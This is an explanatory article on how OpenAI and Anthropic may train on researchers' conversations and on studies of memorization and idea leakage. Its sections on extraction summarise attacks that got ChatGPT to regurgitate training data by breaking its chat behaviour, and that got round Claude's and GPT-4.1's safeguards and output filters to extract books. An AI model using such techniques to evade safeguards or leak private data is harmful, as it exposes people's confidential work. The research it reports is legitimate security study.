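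The programme is open only to selected universities with high research activity, and each participant may invite up to four collaborators from the same institution. Even at full size, it would cover about one in thirteen of the people who use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics each week, though some of the others already have protected accounts through their employers. A participant who returns to a personal account after the year should check the training setting again. Even if OpenAI does not train on messages, it may still analyse them, as it did for its study of academic scientists.

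| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | Trains unless the user turns it off | Trains if the setting is on, as it was in the 2025 pop-up |
| Business, university and API accounts | No training by default | No training by default |
| Turning training off | Protects new conversations | Keeps old and new conversations out of future training |
| Rating a reply | Whole conversation may go into training | Whole conversation may go into training |
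| Private chat modes | No training; may keep a copy for up to 30 days | No training |
| Deleting a chat | Removes it within 30 days, unless OpenAI has already de-identified it | Removes it within 30 days and keeps it out of future training |

### How far an opt-out reaches

Suppose a mathematician uses ChatGPT for ten months before she finds the setting to opt out of training. OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations after she opts out, but it makes no such promise about earlier ones, so ten months of drafts may remain available for training. She could delete them, but OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) makes an exception for content the company has already de-identified and separated from her account, so she may be too late to remove every copy.

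Anthropic's opt-out is broader. Its *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting* says that turning training off also stops the company from using stored chats in future training runs. Opting out doesn't remove chats from runs that have already started or from models already trained on them, so opting out early still matters.

Feedback can override an opt-out at either company. If a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on one reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has turned training off. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may also train on it, even if the user is a commercial customer. A researcher is perhaps most tempted to click thumbs down when the model has just gotten her lemma wrong, and by then the conversation may contain the full statement and several attempts at a proof.

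Codex has an extra setting that controls whether OpenAI may train on additional context from a user's coding environments, the workspaces in which Codex runs. Neither ChatGPT's main switch nor the opt-out form on OpenAI's privacy site changes this setting. It could matter as much as the main switch for someone who keeps a proof in a folder of files and asks Codex to work on it, as many mathematicians now do.

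Safety rules create further exceptions. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a conversation, the company may use it to train models for its safety team, whatever the user chose. It may also keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. This probably affects few mathematicians, but a security researcher or a biologist who asks about viral enzymes seems much more likely to be flagged.

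OpenAI has also narrowed an opt-out that security researchers had relied on. Its Daybreak Blue programme gives approved users access for sensitive cybersecurity work. Le Fil IA reported in *OpenAI prévoit d'entraîner ses modèles sur les données des sessions de cybersécurité* (2026) that OpenAI told these users it would train on their sessions from 29 November 2026, even if they had turned training off. After criticism, OpenAI promised a separate opt-out but did not explain how it would work. OpenAI says the training is meant to strengthen its safeguards against misuse, but the sessions could contain researchers' unpublished work, including security flaws that nobody has fixed.

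A company's copy of a draft matters mainly until the author publishes. Anthropic may keep de-identified chats in its training pipelines for up to five years if the user allows training. A mathematics project can easily take two years from first sketch to public preprint, so five years would cover the whole project. During that time the company might train several generations of models.

### One draft on its way into a training set

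Suppose the mathematician has a personal Claude account with training turned on. She lets Claude read her draft through a Google Drive connection and later pastes the hardest lemma into the chat. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the training data excludes the raw content of files that Claude reads through such a connection but includes anything the user copies into the conversation, such as the lemma. If Claude quotes another passage from the draft in its reply, that passage is probably included too, because Anthropic includes the entire conversation.

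OpenAI then filters out some personal information and looks for duplicates to reduce the risk that a model will repeat its training text, according to the company's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*. Duplicates matter here because someone revising a proof might paste in twenty nearly identical versions. OpenAI doesn't explain how similar two texts must be before it removes one. A filter that looks only for exact copies would keep all twenty if each had a small correction.

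The next step is de-identification. According to the consumer version of Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, Anthropic separates conversations from the user's ID, such as an email address, before using them, and uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. OpenAI has released one of its tools, a small model that finds and masks personal details, and uses an adapted version in its own work. OpenAI built the released model to look for eight kinds of information: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web links, private dates, account numbers and "secrets". Here "secrets" means things like passwords and access keys, not scientific secrets.

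A famous piece of mathematics shows what such a filter would leave behind. Burgers' equation is a one-dimensional relative of Navier–Stokes:

uₜ + u uₓ = ν uₓₓ

The subscripts mean rates of change in time and space. The term u uₓ makes the equation nonlinear and hard to solve directly. Around 1950, Eberhard Hopf and Julian Cole published a substitution that removes the difficulty:

u = −2ν φₓ / φ

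This change of variables reduces Burgers' equation to the heat equation, φₜ = ν φₓₓ, which mathematicians had understood for over a century. Suppose one of its discoverers had first sent the substitution to a chatbot, in a message with his name, a colleague's name and a phone number. A perfect filter for personal details would mask the names and number but leave the discovery, the substitution itself, unchanged.

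A filter that removed every personal detail from a conversation would still leave the formula in place. OpenAI's filter already finds about 98% of the personal details it should on a corrected version of a standard test. To remove the formula, a company would need software that could tell an unpublished lemma from a textbook one. The company would also have little reason to keep the conversation afterwards, because the mathematics is what makes it useful for training. OpenAI warns that its filter is "not an anonymization tool", and in a small field the lemma may even identify its author, since colleagues often know who is working on what.

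The company may then use only a sample of the conversations that remain. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how large a sample they take or how they choose it, and for a long project the rate matters a great deal. If a company picks each conversation independently with probability p, the chance that it picks at least one of n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a company trains on a random 1% of conversations, a project spread over 300 conversations has about a 95% chance of having at least one included. At a rate of one in a thousand, the chance is still about 26%. A real company would probably not choose at random. If it wanted difficult mathematics, it might pick expert sessions far more often than average. But most of the 300 conversations might be about typesetting or a minor bug, so the ones included may not contain the key idea.

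Finally, the selected text enters training. OpenAI also increasingly trains on synthetic data, meaning text that a model has written. A model could write a practice problem from the mathematician's lemma, and that problem might not share a sentence with her draft. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explains whether deleting the original chat would also remove such a problem.

### What "improving models" can mean

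The blog post *your data never left your computer* (2026) reports Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying that OpenAI, like every company that makes language models, uses feedback and de-identified data to improve its products, ChatGPT and Codex. The reported statement doesn't explain how the data is used. A company could improve a model by training on a proof, which directly changes the model's weights. It could also use the data in ways that don't directly change the weights, such as counting how often users reject the model's proofs or adding the problem to a private test.

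OpenAI's US privacy policy also allows the company to use de-identified data for research and to improve its services. The opt-out it offers covers only training. The policy doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will learn nothing from the chats of users who opt out, though they might reasonably believe it does.

Stanford CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their models. Its December 2025 *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers o3 and o4-mini, gives OpenAI zero both for disclosing which of its products supplied training data and for explaining how it notified those products' users. OpenAI had said only that its sources included information that users "provide or generate". It also scored zero for disclosing how it processed its data, how much data it used and whether any outside organisation had direct access to the data.

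These questions were not demanding. A company could earn the point for the first with a sentence naming the chatbot and any other product that supplied data, without saying how many conversations it used or at what stage. OpenAI scored zero for notification. Its help pages do tell ChatGPT users about training, but they don't connect any particular product's data to any particular model. The scores also concern models that OpenAI has long since replaced, so they are evidence of its habits but can't show what went into the model that solved Navier–Stokes.

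Researchers who ask about their own conversations have also struggled to get clear answers. Andreas Thom, a mathematician in Dresden, had spent months with a colleague discussing the expander matching problem in ChatGPT. When an OpenAI system worked on a proof in the same area, he asked whether their conversations had entered the training data and whether the system could have accessed them while it worked. By his account, Mark Sellke of OpenAI replied in one line that this did not happen. Notebookcheck reported that Thom now argues the reply dealt only with direct access, and calls it unjustifiably broad and, in hindsight, dishonest. The reply leaves it unclear whether OpenAI trained on his conversations, but doesn't show that it did.

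OpenAI may have an innocent reason for saying it "cannot rule out" a contribution from Buckmaster and Alpöge's data. Once it has separated a conversation from an account, it can't use the account to trace the conversation, and it has promised not to try to re-identify people. It could still search its training text for distinctive formulas if the mathematicians supplied them.

### Storage, human access and locally run models

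Authorised OpenAI staff and contractors may look at ChatGPT conversations to investigate abuse, help with technical problems or handle legal matters, even if the user has opted out of training. Opting out only stops them from looking at conversations to improve the models. *ChatGPT privacy, model training, and more*, a guide from Brigham Young University, rightly warns that allowing training gives OpenAI access to everything users share, however confidential, but this makes the setting seem more powerful than it is. OpenAI also says that it logs all access to users' content, so records should exist that could confirm or disprove an accusation that someone looked at a user's conversations.

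Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. They allege that the company misled them about privacy, since "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations. They don't allege that anyone took research ideas.

Business contracts usually allow some storage. OpenAI may keep API text for up to 30 days to provide the service and detect abuse, according to a clause archived by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic also normally deletes API text within 30 days. It stores business customers' conversations in the ordinary chat interface until the customers delete them. Universities on ChatGPT Edu can set their own retention period, according to OpenAI's (2026) commitments to business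 customers. These customers' own administrators may be able to read the chats, which could expose a researcher's unpublished work to colleagues.

Zero data retention agreements give stronger protection because the provider keeps neither the prompt nor the reply after processing a request, which leaves no stored text for later training or look-up. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which the law requires OpenAI to report. OpenAI offers zero data retention to eligible API customers, so a mathematician with an ordinary ChatGPT account can't choose it.

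A court order can override a company's promise to delete data. In 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that users had deleted. Customers with zero retention were unaffected because OpenAI had not stored their text.

These agreements no longer cover every model. From 9 June 2026 Anthropic required everything that customers sent to its most powerful models to be stored for 30 days, as its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out. This was to detect misuse that shows up only across several requests. The rule also applied on other companies' cloud platforms, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, so customers couldn't avoid it by buying access elsewhere. A laboratory that needed zero retention for its secret data therefore couldn't use these models.

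OpenAI took advantage of this in August by previewing a system that looks for misuse across related requests while the text stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff would receive only the type and severity of a warning. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's rule. Two weeks later, Anthropic began to back away from its rule after business customers complained, as Willing reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026). Its replacement system should eventually give those customers the privacy of zero retention. Competition improved privacy within a few months in this case, but for customers with far more bargaining power than a single mathematician.

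Researchers can avoid the provider by running a model themselves. Some developers publish their models' weights, and these models can run on suitable hardware, such as a university server or a powerful desktop computer. The draft then never reaches the developer. The user has to pay for the hardware and is limited to what the downloadable models can do. She should also check the surrounding software, since a local model that searches the web may send parts of her lemma to a search engine.

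### Confidentiality rules, trade secrets and patents

An author's settings can't protect a draft that somebody else uploads, so funders regulate reviewers directly. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health barred grant reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. Later that year the National Science Foundation told its reviewers not to upload proposals to AI tools it had not approved. A reviewer who turns training off still breaks rules like these, because giving the proposal to an outside company breaches confidentiality. The rules are hard to enforce because a funder can't normally see what a reviewer pastes into a personal account.

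For companies and applied scientists, an upload can also weaken legal rights. US law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. If an employee pastes a manufacturing process into a consumer chatbot whose terms permit training and human review, an opponent in court could argue that the company didn't take those steps. A business contract with confidentiality terms makes that argument much weaker.

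Patents require an invention to be new. In Europe, an inventor can generally lose that novelty by making the invention available to the public before filing. The United States gives inventors a year to file after their own disclosure. Typing an invention into a private chat is not publication in the ordinary sense, but a challenger might argue that the provider had no duty to keep it confidential. Whether a court would agree probably depends on the provider's terms. A stranger might also get the idea from a later model and publish it first. These risks matter more for a gene-editing enzyme than for a theorem about fluids, because nobody can patent a theorem.

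### The corporate scares of 2023

Companies started worrying about leaks within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In January 2023, Business Insider reported that a lawyer at Amazon had warned employees not to give ChatGPT confidential information, including code. The lawyer was concerned that OpenAI might train on what employees typed, and claimed to have seen output that closely matched existing Amazon material.

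The evidence doesn't establish that ChatGPT leaked Amazon's secrets, though people have often retold the story that way. ChatGPT had been public for less than two months, and the model behind it had learned mostly from text written before late 2021. For employees' chats to have caused the match, OpenAI would have had to collect them, train on them and release the updated model within weeks. The model could more easily have learned similar text from the public internet or produced standard code that resembled Amazon's. The warning, as reported, included no example that outsiders could check.

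Korean media reported in spring 2023 that employees in Samsung's semiconductor business had put confidential material into ChatGPT three times within about 20 days of getting permission to use it. Two had pasted in source code, and a third had used it to turn a recorded meeting into minutes. Samsung first limited the length of prompts, then in May banned generative AI tools on company devices because it worried that it couldn't retrieve or delete material on outside servers. Nobody showed that OpenAI trained on Samsung's code or that ChatGPT gave any of it to another user.

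## Whether models repeat rare training text

Computer scientists have been measuring how much models repeat their training text since about 2018. They have found that models can reproduce some of it word for word, but mostly passages that occur many times. A mathematician's draft might occur once in a company's conversation data, or fifty times if she kept pasting in new versions.

### Planting a secret

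The cleanest test for memorization is to plant a secret, called a canary, in the training data. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a collection of financial news and trained a small language model on it. The digits were random, so the model could not have inferred them from the rest of its training data.

The team then calculated how likely the model considered the sentence with each of the billion possible nine-digit numbers, and ranked the numbers from most to least likely. The planted number came first. The runner-up, which differed from it by one digit, was about 15 times less likely. To express such results on a common scale, they defined a quantity called exposure:

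exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

For the planted number this gives

log₂(10⁹) − log₂(1) ≈ 29.9 − 0 = 29.9 bits

which is the highest possible score for nine digits. If the number had ranked 1,000th, its exposure would have been about 19.9 bits. If the model had learned nothing about it, the number would typically have landed around the middle of the list, for an exposure of 1 bit. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses that someone with access to the model would need.

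A model can have high exposure for a secret without revealing it in normal use. In this experiment, the model's most likely next digit after "The random number is" was 0, so someone who let it continue would not have seen the planted number. Exposure is useful because it detects traces that never appear in the output, and *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses it for that reason. But it requires a list of equally plausible alternatives, which exists for a nine-digit number but not for a lemma.

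Carlini and colleagues also tested Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails. It was trained on millions of users' emails, so it is one of the closest published parallels to a chatbot trained on conversations. The researchers planted random word sequences between one and 10,000 times among roughly a billion training sequences. Planting a sequence once had no measurable effect. A sequence planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of 10 bits, which made it about 1,000 times more likely than a random alternative but still far too unlikely to appear as a suggestion. This is reassuring about rare text, but Smart Compose had only millions of weights, and many later models have thousands of times more.

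### The early extraction experiments

Later experiments looked for real training text instead of planted numbers. Those from 2020 to 2023 tested models that companies have since replaced several times, but the patterns they found still hold.

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports generating 600,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-2 and selecting 1,800 that looked memorized. Checks against the web and the training data confirmed that 604 were. Most were text such as news headlines, software licences and error logs, but 32 contained contact details. One sample listed the usernames of six people from an online chat that appeared in a single training document.

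One document in GPT-2's training data repeated some web links more often than others, which made it possible to test how repetition affects memorization. The largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times and none of the listed links that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest version, with 117 million parameters, needed extra help to reproduce even the link that occurred 359 times. There was no fixed threshold, however, since the largest version also reproduced an 87-character random string that occurred only ten times.

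In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured these effects on GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on a public text collection called the Pile. They gave each model the opening of a training passage and checked whether its continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of matches by 19 percentage points. Matches also became steadily more common as the number of copies of a passage in the training data grew. The largest model completed 33% of the passages when given a 50-token opening and 65% when given a 450-token opening.

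These percentages are high because the team chose many passages that appear more than once in the Pile. From a random sample, they estimated that the largest model could reproduce at least 1% of the Pile. As a control, they tested GPT-2, which had not trained on the Pile. It completed about 6% of the test passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, so the difference must come largely from memorization. They concluded that models of this size rarely memorize text that occurs once, but warned that much larger models might memorize text that occurs only a few times.

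The effect of the opening's length mostly helps the mathematician. A stranger who has never seen her draft can't type its first 450 tokens, so he is unlikely to get the model to produce the rest. But the same effect means that a few short test prompts can't rule out that a model has memorized the draft.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) showed that ChatGPT could be made to repeat its training data, even though post-training had taught it to answer people instead of continuing their text. When the researchers used simple prompts, only 0.02% of its output consisted of long passages copied from the web, which made it seem safer than it was. They then used prompts that broke the chat behaviour and recovered over 10,000 different training passages for $200, the longest more than 4,000 characters. The passages included snippets of research papers,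 the whole abstract of a paper in *Nature*, and personal information about dozens of people.

The researchers counted ChatGPT's output as memorized only if they found it in nine terabytes of public text. If ChatGPT had output someone's private draft, they would have missed it, because the draft would not have been in that collection. The experiment shows that post-training had hidden memorized text without removing it, but it can't show whether ChatGPT had memorized any users' conversations.

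### Books in open and commercial models

An average such as 1% could mean that a model has memorized a little of everything or all of a few things. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested this on 200 books and 14 models with downloadable weights. They slid a window along each book and calculated the probability that the model would continue each 50-token opening with exactly the next 50 tokens. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

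p(passage) = p(t₅₁ | t₁ … t₅₀) × p(t₅₂ | t₁ … t₅₁) × … × p(t₁₀₀ | t₁ … t₉₉)

The chance of a 50-token passage is the product of the chances of its tokens, so even if the model gave every correct token a 90% chance, the whole passage would have a chance of about 0.5%. The team counted a passage as memorized if its chance was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. As a check, they ran the same test on a novel published after the models' training. Apart from its copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage in it had a chance as high as one in a quadrillion.

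Most of the models had memorized very little of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of the passages in the book collection on average, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it could produce a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. The tests recovered less than 0.4% of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* from any of the models, although it was in the same collection. Models probably memorize more of popular books because people quote and repost them all over the web. An unpublished draft isn't quoted online, so in this respect it is much more like *Sandman Slim*.

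In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract books from commercial products, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. In August and September 2025, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They first had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1. The test settings differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the models.

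Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. The method failed on all four products for Courtney Milan's romance novel *The Duchess War* and for a 2025 novel that was too new to be in the training data. The four models are now old, but the experiment shows that long memorized texts can be extracted from a product even when it has safeguards.

Tests that look only for exact copies can miss memorized text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports passages that a model had essentially no chance of reproducing exactly but more than an 80% chance of reproducing with at most five small edits. According to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), further training can also make a model produce memorized text that it normally does not.

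A match can also make a model seem to have memorized text when it hasn't. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes a case in which models reproduced training text and similar unseen text at about the same rate, because they were copying from the prompt. If the mathematician tests a model by typing in the first half of her proof and it writes the second half, it may have worked out how the argument ends. She would need to compare this result with how the model does on similar proofs that it cannot have seen.

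### How much a model can store

Companies sometimes argue that a model is too small to contain its training data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can hold. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so the models could improve only by memorizing. The amount memorized stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter, however much data the team added. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares this with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, which was based on made-up facts.

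For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues had to separate memorization from general skill. They compared the model with a reference model that captures what one could learn from text of that kind in general. The number of memorized bits in a text x is then roughly

log₂ [p_model(x) / p_reference(x)]

or zero if the reference model finds the text at least as likely. A model that can do arithmetic might give the value of 2¹⁰⁰ correctly without having memorized it, and this definition gives it no credit for memorization if the reference model can do the same.

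The capacity figure gives an estimate of how much space a model has for one draft. Suppose a model has 8 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, like one of Meta's Llama 3 models. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 29 billion bits, or 0.0019 bits per training token. If the mathematician's 10,000-word draft comes to 15,000 tokens, its equal share of the space would be about 29 bits, slightly less than it takes to store a nine-digit number.

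However, models don't divide their capacity equally among training texts, as *1984* shows. If the same rate held for a model with a trillion parameters, it could store 3.6 trillion bits. That is enough for about 45 million drafts like hers, if the draft compresses to 10 kilobytes, so such a model would have room to memorize it. The draft is protected only because the model's capacity must also cover trillions of other tokens, and repetition in the training data weakens this protection.

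When Morris and colleagues trained models on enough carefully deduplicated text, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. This suggests that a model usually won't repeat a passage word for word if it occurs only once in a huge training set. However, they measured how much a model can memorize using models with at most 20 million parameters, so applying their estimate to the largest commercial models is a large extrapolation.

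### Text used in post-training

Most of these experiments concern pretraining text, but a single draft would make up a much larger share of the data in post-training. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models reproduce post-training text, using models whose developers had published that data.

One model, OLMo 2, had learned from 939,000 example questions and answers. The team generated a million samples from it and looked for the closest training example to each. They compared the texts using embeddings, lists of numbers that another model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Letter-by-letter comparison suggested that OLMo 2 had memorized almost nothing, but comparing embeddings showed at least ten times as much memorization. In one case, the model produced an arithmetic question from its training data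 with the same correct answer and nearly the same working, but different wrong answer choices. The embedding score was 0.99 out of 1, while the letter-by-letter score was 0.70.

A letter-by-letter test could miss text copied from a research draft if the model changed the names of the variables. Comparing embeddings, however, can overstate copying, because school exercises resemble each other and a model could produce a close match by chance. A close match to an unusual lemma would be much stronger evidence of copying.

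Their results for reinforcement learning are more surprising, because that stage rewards good answers and does not directly teach the model to write the questions. Yet a model called Open-Reasoner-Zero reproduced some of its practice questions word for word, including one about dividing polynomials, and then solved them. Reinforcement learning had raised the probability of the model writing some questions from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, a millionfold increase. If a company used the mathematician's unproved lemma as a practice problem, the model might later reproduce the lemma, followed by a proof she has never seen.

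Barbero and colleagues did not test closed models. Their method requires control over the hidden formatting that marks whose turn it is in a chat, which commercial products don't normally give users. This makes the method hard to use against ChatGPT or Claude but doesn't show that those models have memorized less.

Memorization also depends on how a company turns conversations into training examples. If it makes a separate example from each turn and includes the whole conversation up to that point, a lemma in the first message of a 30-turn conversation would appear in 30 examples. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) found that this kind of repetition increases memorization in chatbots built for narrow tasks. It also found that memorization falls when a conversation could reasonably continue in many ways, which is true of most discussions about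 research.

A company might instead train the model only to produce the assistant's replies and treat the user's messages as background, but the model could still memorize those messages. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that models can memorize personal details that appear only in such background text. An assistant that checks a lemma also usually restates it in the reply, so the model would still be trained to produce it.

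### One draft or fifty versions

The most direct recent evidence on the number of copies comes from *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026). The researchers gave two open models the exact openings of 1,000 training passages and counted how often each produced the next 50 tokens.

| Copies of the passage in the training data | Passages tested | Comma | DFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 938 | 0.9% | 0.8% |
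| 2–9 | 36 | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 or more | 26 | 48.5% | 45.0% |

More than half of Comma's successes came from the 26 most repeated passages. The large jump at ten copies is therefore based on a small sample, and these passages may differ from the others in more than the number of copies. For example, text that occurs many times is often boilerplate, which is easy to predict. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) notes that most studies of repetition either rely on duplicates already in the pretraining data or test only a few levels of repetition.

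If the mathematician's draft occurs once in the training data, verbatim leakage is possible but unlikely. Based on the first row, someone who already had the exact opening of a passage would get the continuation in roughly one attempt out of a hundred, and some of those successes probably involve text that any good model could complete. A stranger without the opening would do much worse.

A model memorizes a repeated text less when the copies are revised versions rather than exact duplicates, but the difference can be small. For *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted 100 invented passages of 100 tokens each in a set of books and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on them. They then used membership inference, a statistical test of whether a text was in the training data. A score of 0.5 means the test does no better than guessing, and 1 means it is always right.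 Passages planted once scored 0.59, and passages planted ten times scored 0.90. Changing four tokens in each repeated version lowered the score only to 0.87, and changing about a third of the tokens lowered it to 0.68.

*AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Imperial College London, 2026) reports that later work by the group found that near-copies with 10% of their text changed keep 60–80% of the effect of exact copies. A mathematician who revises a proof may leave the main lemma untouched for months, so the most valuable part of the draft may also be the most repeated. These figures measure the trace a passage leaves in the model, which can be clear even if the model never reproduces the passage.

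How many of the fifty versions reach the training set depends on how she used the chatbot and how the company selects conversations. Suppose the company trains on a random 1% of conversations. If each version is in a separate conversation, there is about a 39% chance that at least one gets in, but less than one chance in a billion that ten or more do. If all fifty are in one long conversation, there is a 1% chance that they all get in and a 99% chance that none does. If the company instead selects half of all expert mathematics sessions, about 25 of fifty separate versions would get in.

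Memorization also depends on how many times the model passes over the data. The planted nine-digit number occurred only once in the news collection, but the model trained on the whole collection repeatedly and processed the number each time. A small post-training set, several passes and many versions of the same lemma would together create the conditions in which models memorize most. Removing near-duplicates would reduce memorization, if the company's filter recognized them.

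No published study appears to have tested this with real research conversations. Smart Compose was trained on real private messages, but its canaries were random words and the model was tiny by current standards. The book experiments used large models but public text. A draft in a chat is also mixed with questions, corrections and the model's own suggestions, and it's hard to say whether that would make memorization easier or harder. A laboratory could test this by planting invented lemmas in artificial conversations, some once and some in fifty versions, and measuring their exposure after training.

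### The developers' reply

AI developers say that repetition is rare and that they filter it out. Cooper and colleagues note that companies facing copyright suits have called memorization a rare "bug". The evidence supports them for the average passage, and even more strongly for ordinary use, since people rarely paste in the exact opening of somebody else's unpublished text. But models have memorized a few texts, including some popular books, and a low average rate doesn't protect a researcher whose lemma is among them.

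The safeguards also have some effect. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of Harry Potter, and Ahmed and colleagues had to limit the length of each reply to avoid triggering output filters. But a filter that compares outputs with famous books would not catch an unpublished lemma, so the company would have to check outputs against its conversation data too. The OpenAI employee who told Willison that the company takes great pains to prevent regurgitation would not describe how, so outsiders can't tell whether it runs this check.

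A filter on a public chatbot also does not protect customers when a company uses its own model for research without the filter. If that model reproduced a customer's lemma during a long calculation, the company's agents could build on it, and the finished paper might contain no sentences from her draft.

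## Whether a model can use an idea without repeating it

Idea leakage is a harder problem for researchers than verbatim copying, because a search for matching text would miss it. The valuable part of a year's work may be a lemma, a promising direction, or the knowledge that one method works where others failed, any of which can be stated in a line or two.

OpenAI defended its Navier–Stokes result partly by noting that its proofs "differ significantly" from those of Buckmaster and Alpöge. This difference is good evidence against copying but weaker evidence against idea leakage, because two people who learn that a method works can use it to write very different proofs.

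A small hint has more effect when many agents work on a problem at once. Suppose a model tries the change of variables that a proof needs in one attempt out of a million, and training on a researcher's conversations raises that to one in 10,000. Anyone who tested the model a few times would not notice the difference. But if 10,000 agents make one attempt each, the chance that at least one of them tries it rises from about 1% to about 63%. If a computer can check the proof, one success is enough. The hundredfold increase is invented for illustration, so this example doesn't show whether training on conversations can have such an effect.

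### Combining facts from separate documents

The mathematician may never have written her strategy down in one place. One session might cover a failed estimate, another a special case, and a third the reason for an odd choice of norm. A model would have to combine these to learn the strategy.

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can use information without repeating it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further on a small, specialised dataset) on statements about five real cities, identified only by labels such as "City 50337". Each statement gave the distance or direction between a labelled city and a known one at least 2,000 km away. One distance only places a city somewhere on a circle, so the model had to combine several statements to locate it. After training on about 5,000 statements per city, the model named the right city 56% of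 the time, without seeing any of the statements again or writing out any reasoning.

The same team trained the model on inputs and outputs of simple functions, and it could often write down the formula, such as x + 14. It did much worse when the examples came from an unlabelled mixture of two functions. The datasets had thousands of examples built to teach one thing, whereas real conversations are full of irrelevant material. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the team gave both models. Both are long obsolete, and the trend suggests that current models would do better still.

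Knowing two facts doesn't guarantee that a model can combine them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans taught models invented facts in separate documents, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models knew each fact, but did no better than chance when they had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse immediately. They usually succeeded if they could write out the steps first, and they could often answer immediately if they had learned one of the two facts in pretraining.

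Neither condition would protect the mathematician much. Models that work on research problems write out long chains of reasoning, and a new lemma is usually useful because it connects to known results. A model that had learned the substitution for Burgers' equation only from its discoverer's chats would still have known from textbooks how to solve the resulting heat equation.

Training on a description of a method might also change which methods a model tries. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German. When they later prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training had only described this behaviour. Similarly, a researcher's note that an estimate works for a certain class of equations might lead a model to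 try that estimate, but answering in German is very different from doing research mathematics.

### How a new fact spreads

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time, and checked where each text's key word appeared afterwards. One text linked joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also became more likely to give vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. Key words tended to appear in other contexts like this if they were surprising, meaning that the model had given them a probability below about one in 1,000 before training. More probable words mostly did not spread.

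The spillover appeared after the model had trained on a text only three times. However, each batch contained eight texts, and the new text appeared in one of every 20 batches, so it made up one text in 160. A lemma would make up a far smaller share of a commercial training set.

Using vermilion for sand is a mistake, but the same crude tendency to try an unusual move in the wrong places may be useful when agents search for a proof, because a checker rejects the failures. An unexpected change of variables is also the kind of improbable step that would spread most by this measure.

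Training a model on more text about a fact can make it use that fact much more sensibly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents about a false claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One such claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F (the right figure is 350 °F). The model then used the wrong temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven, and the claim also affected its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. The variety of the documents contributed much to this effect. Claims that contradicted basic science were more fragile, but that wouldn't be a problem for a true lemma.

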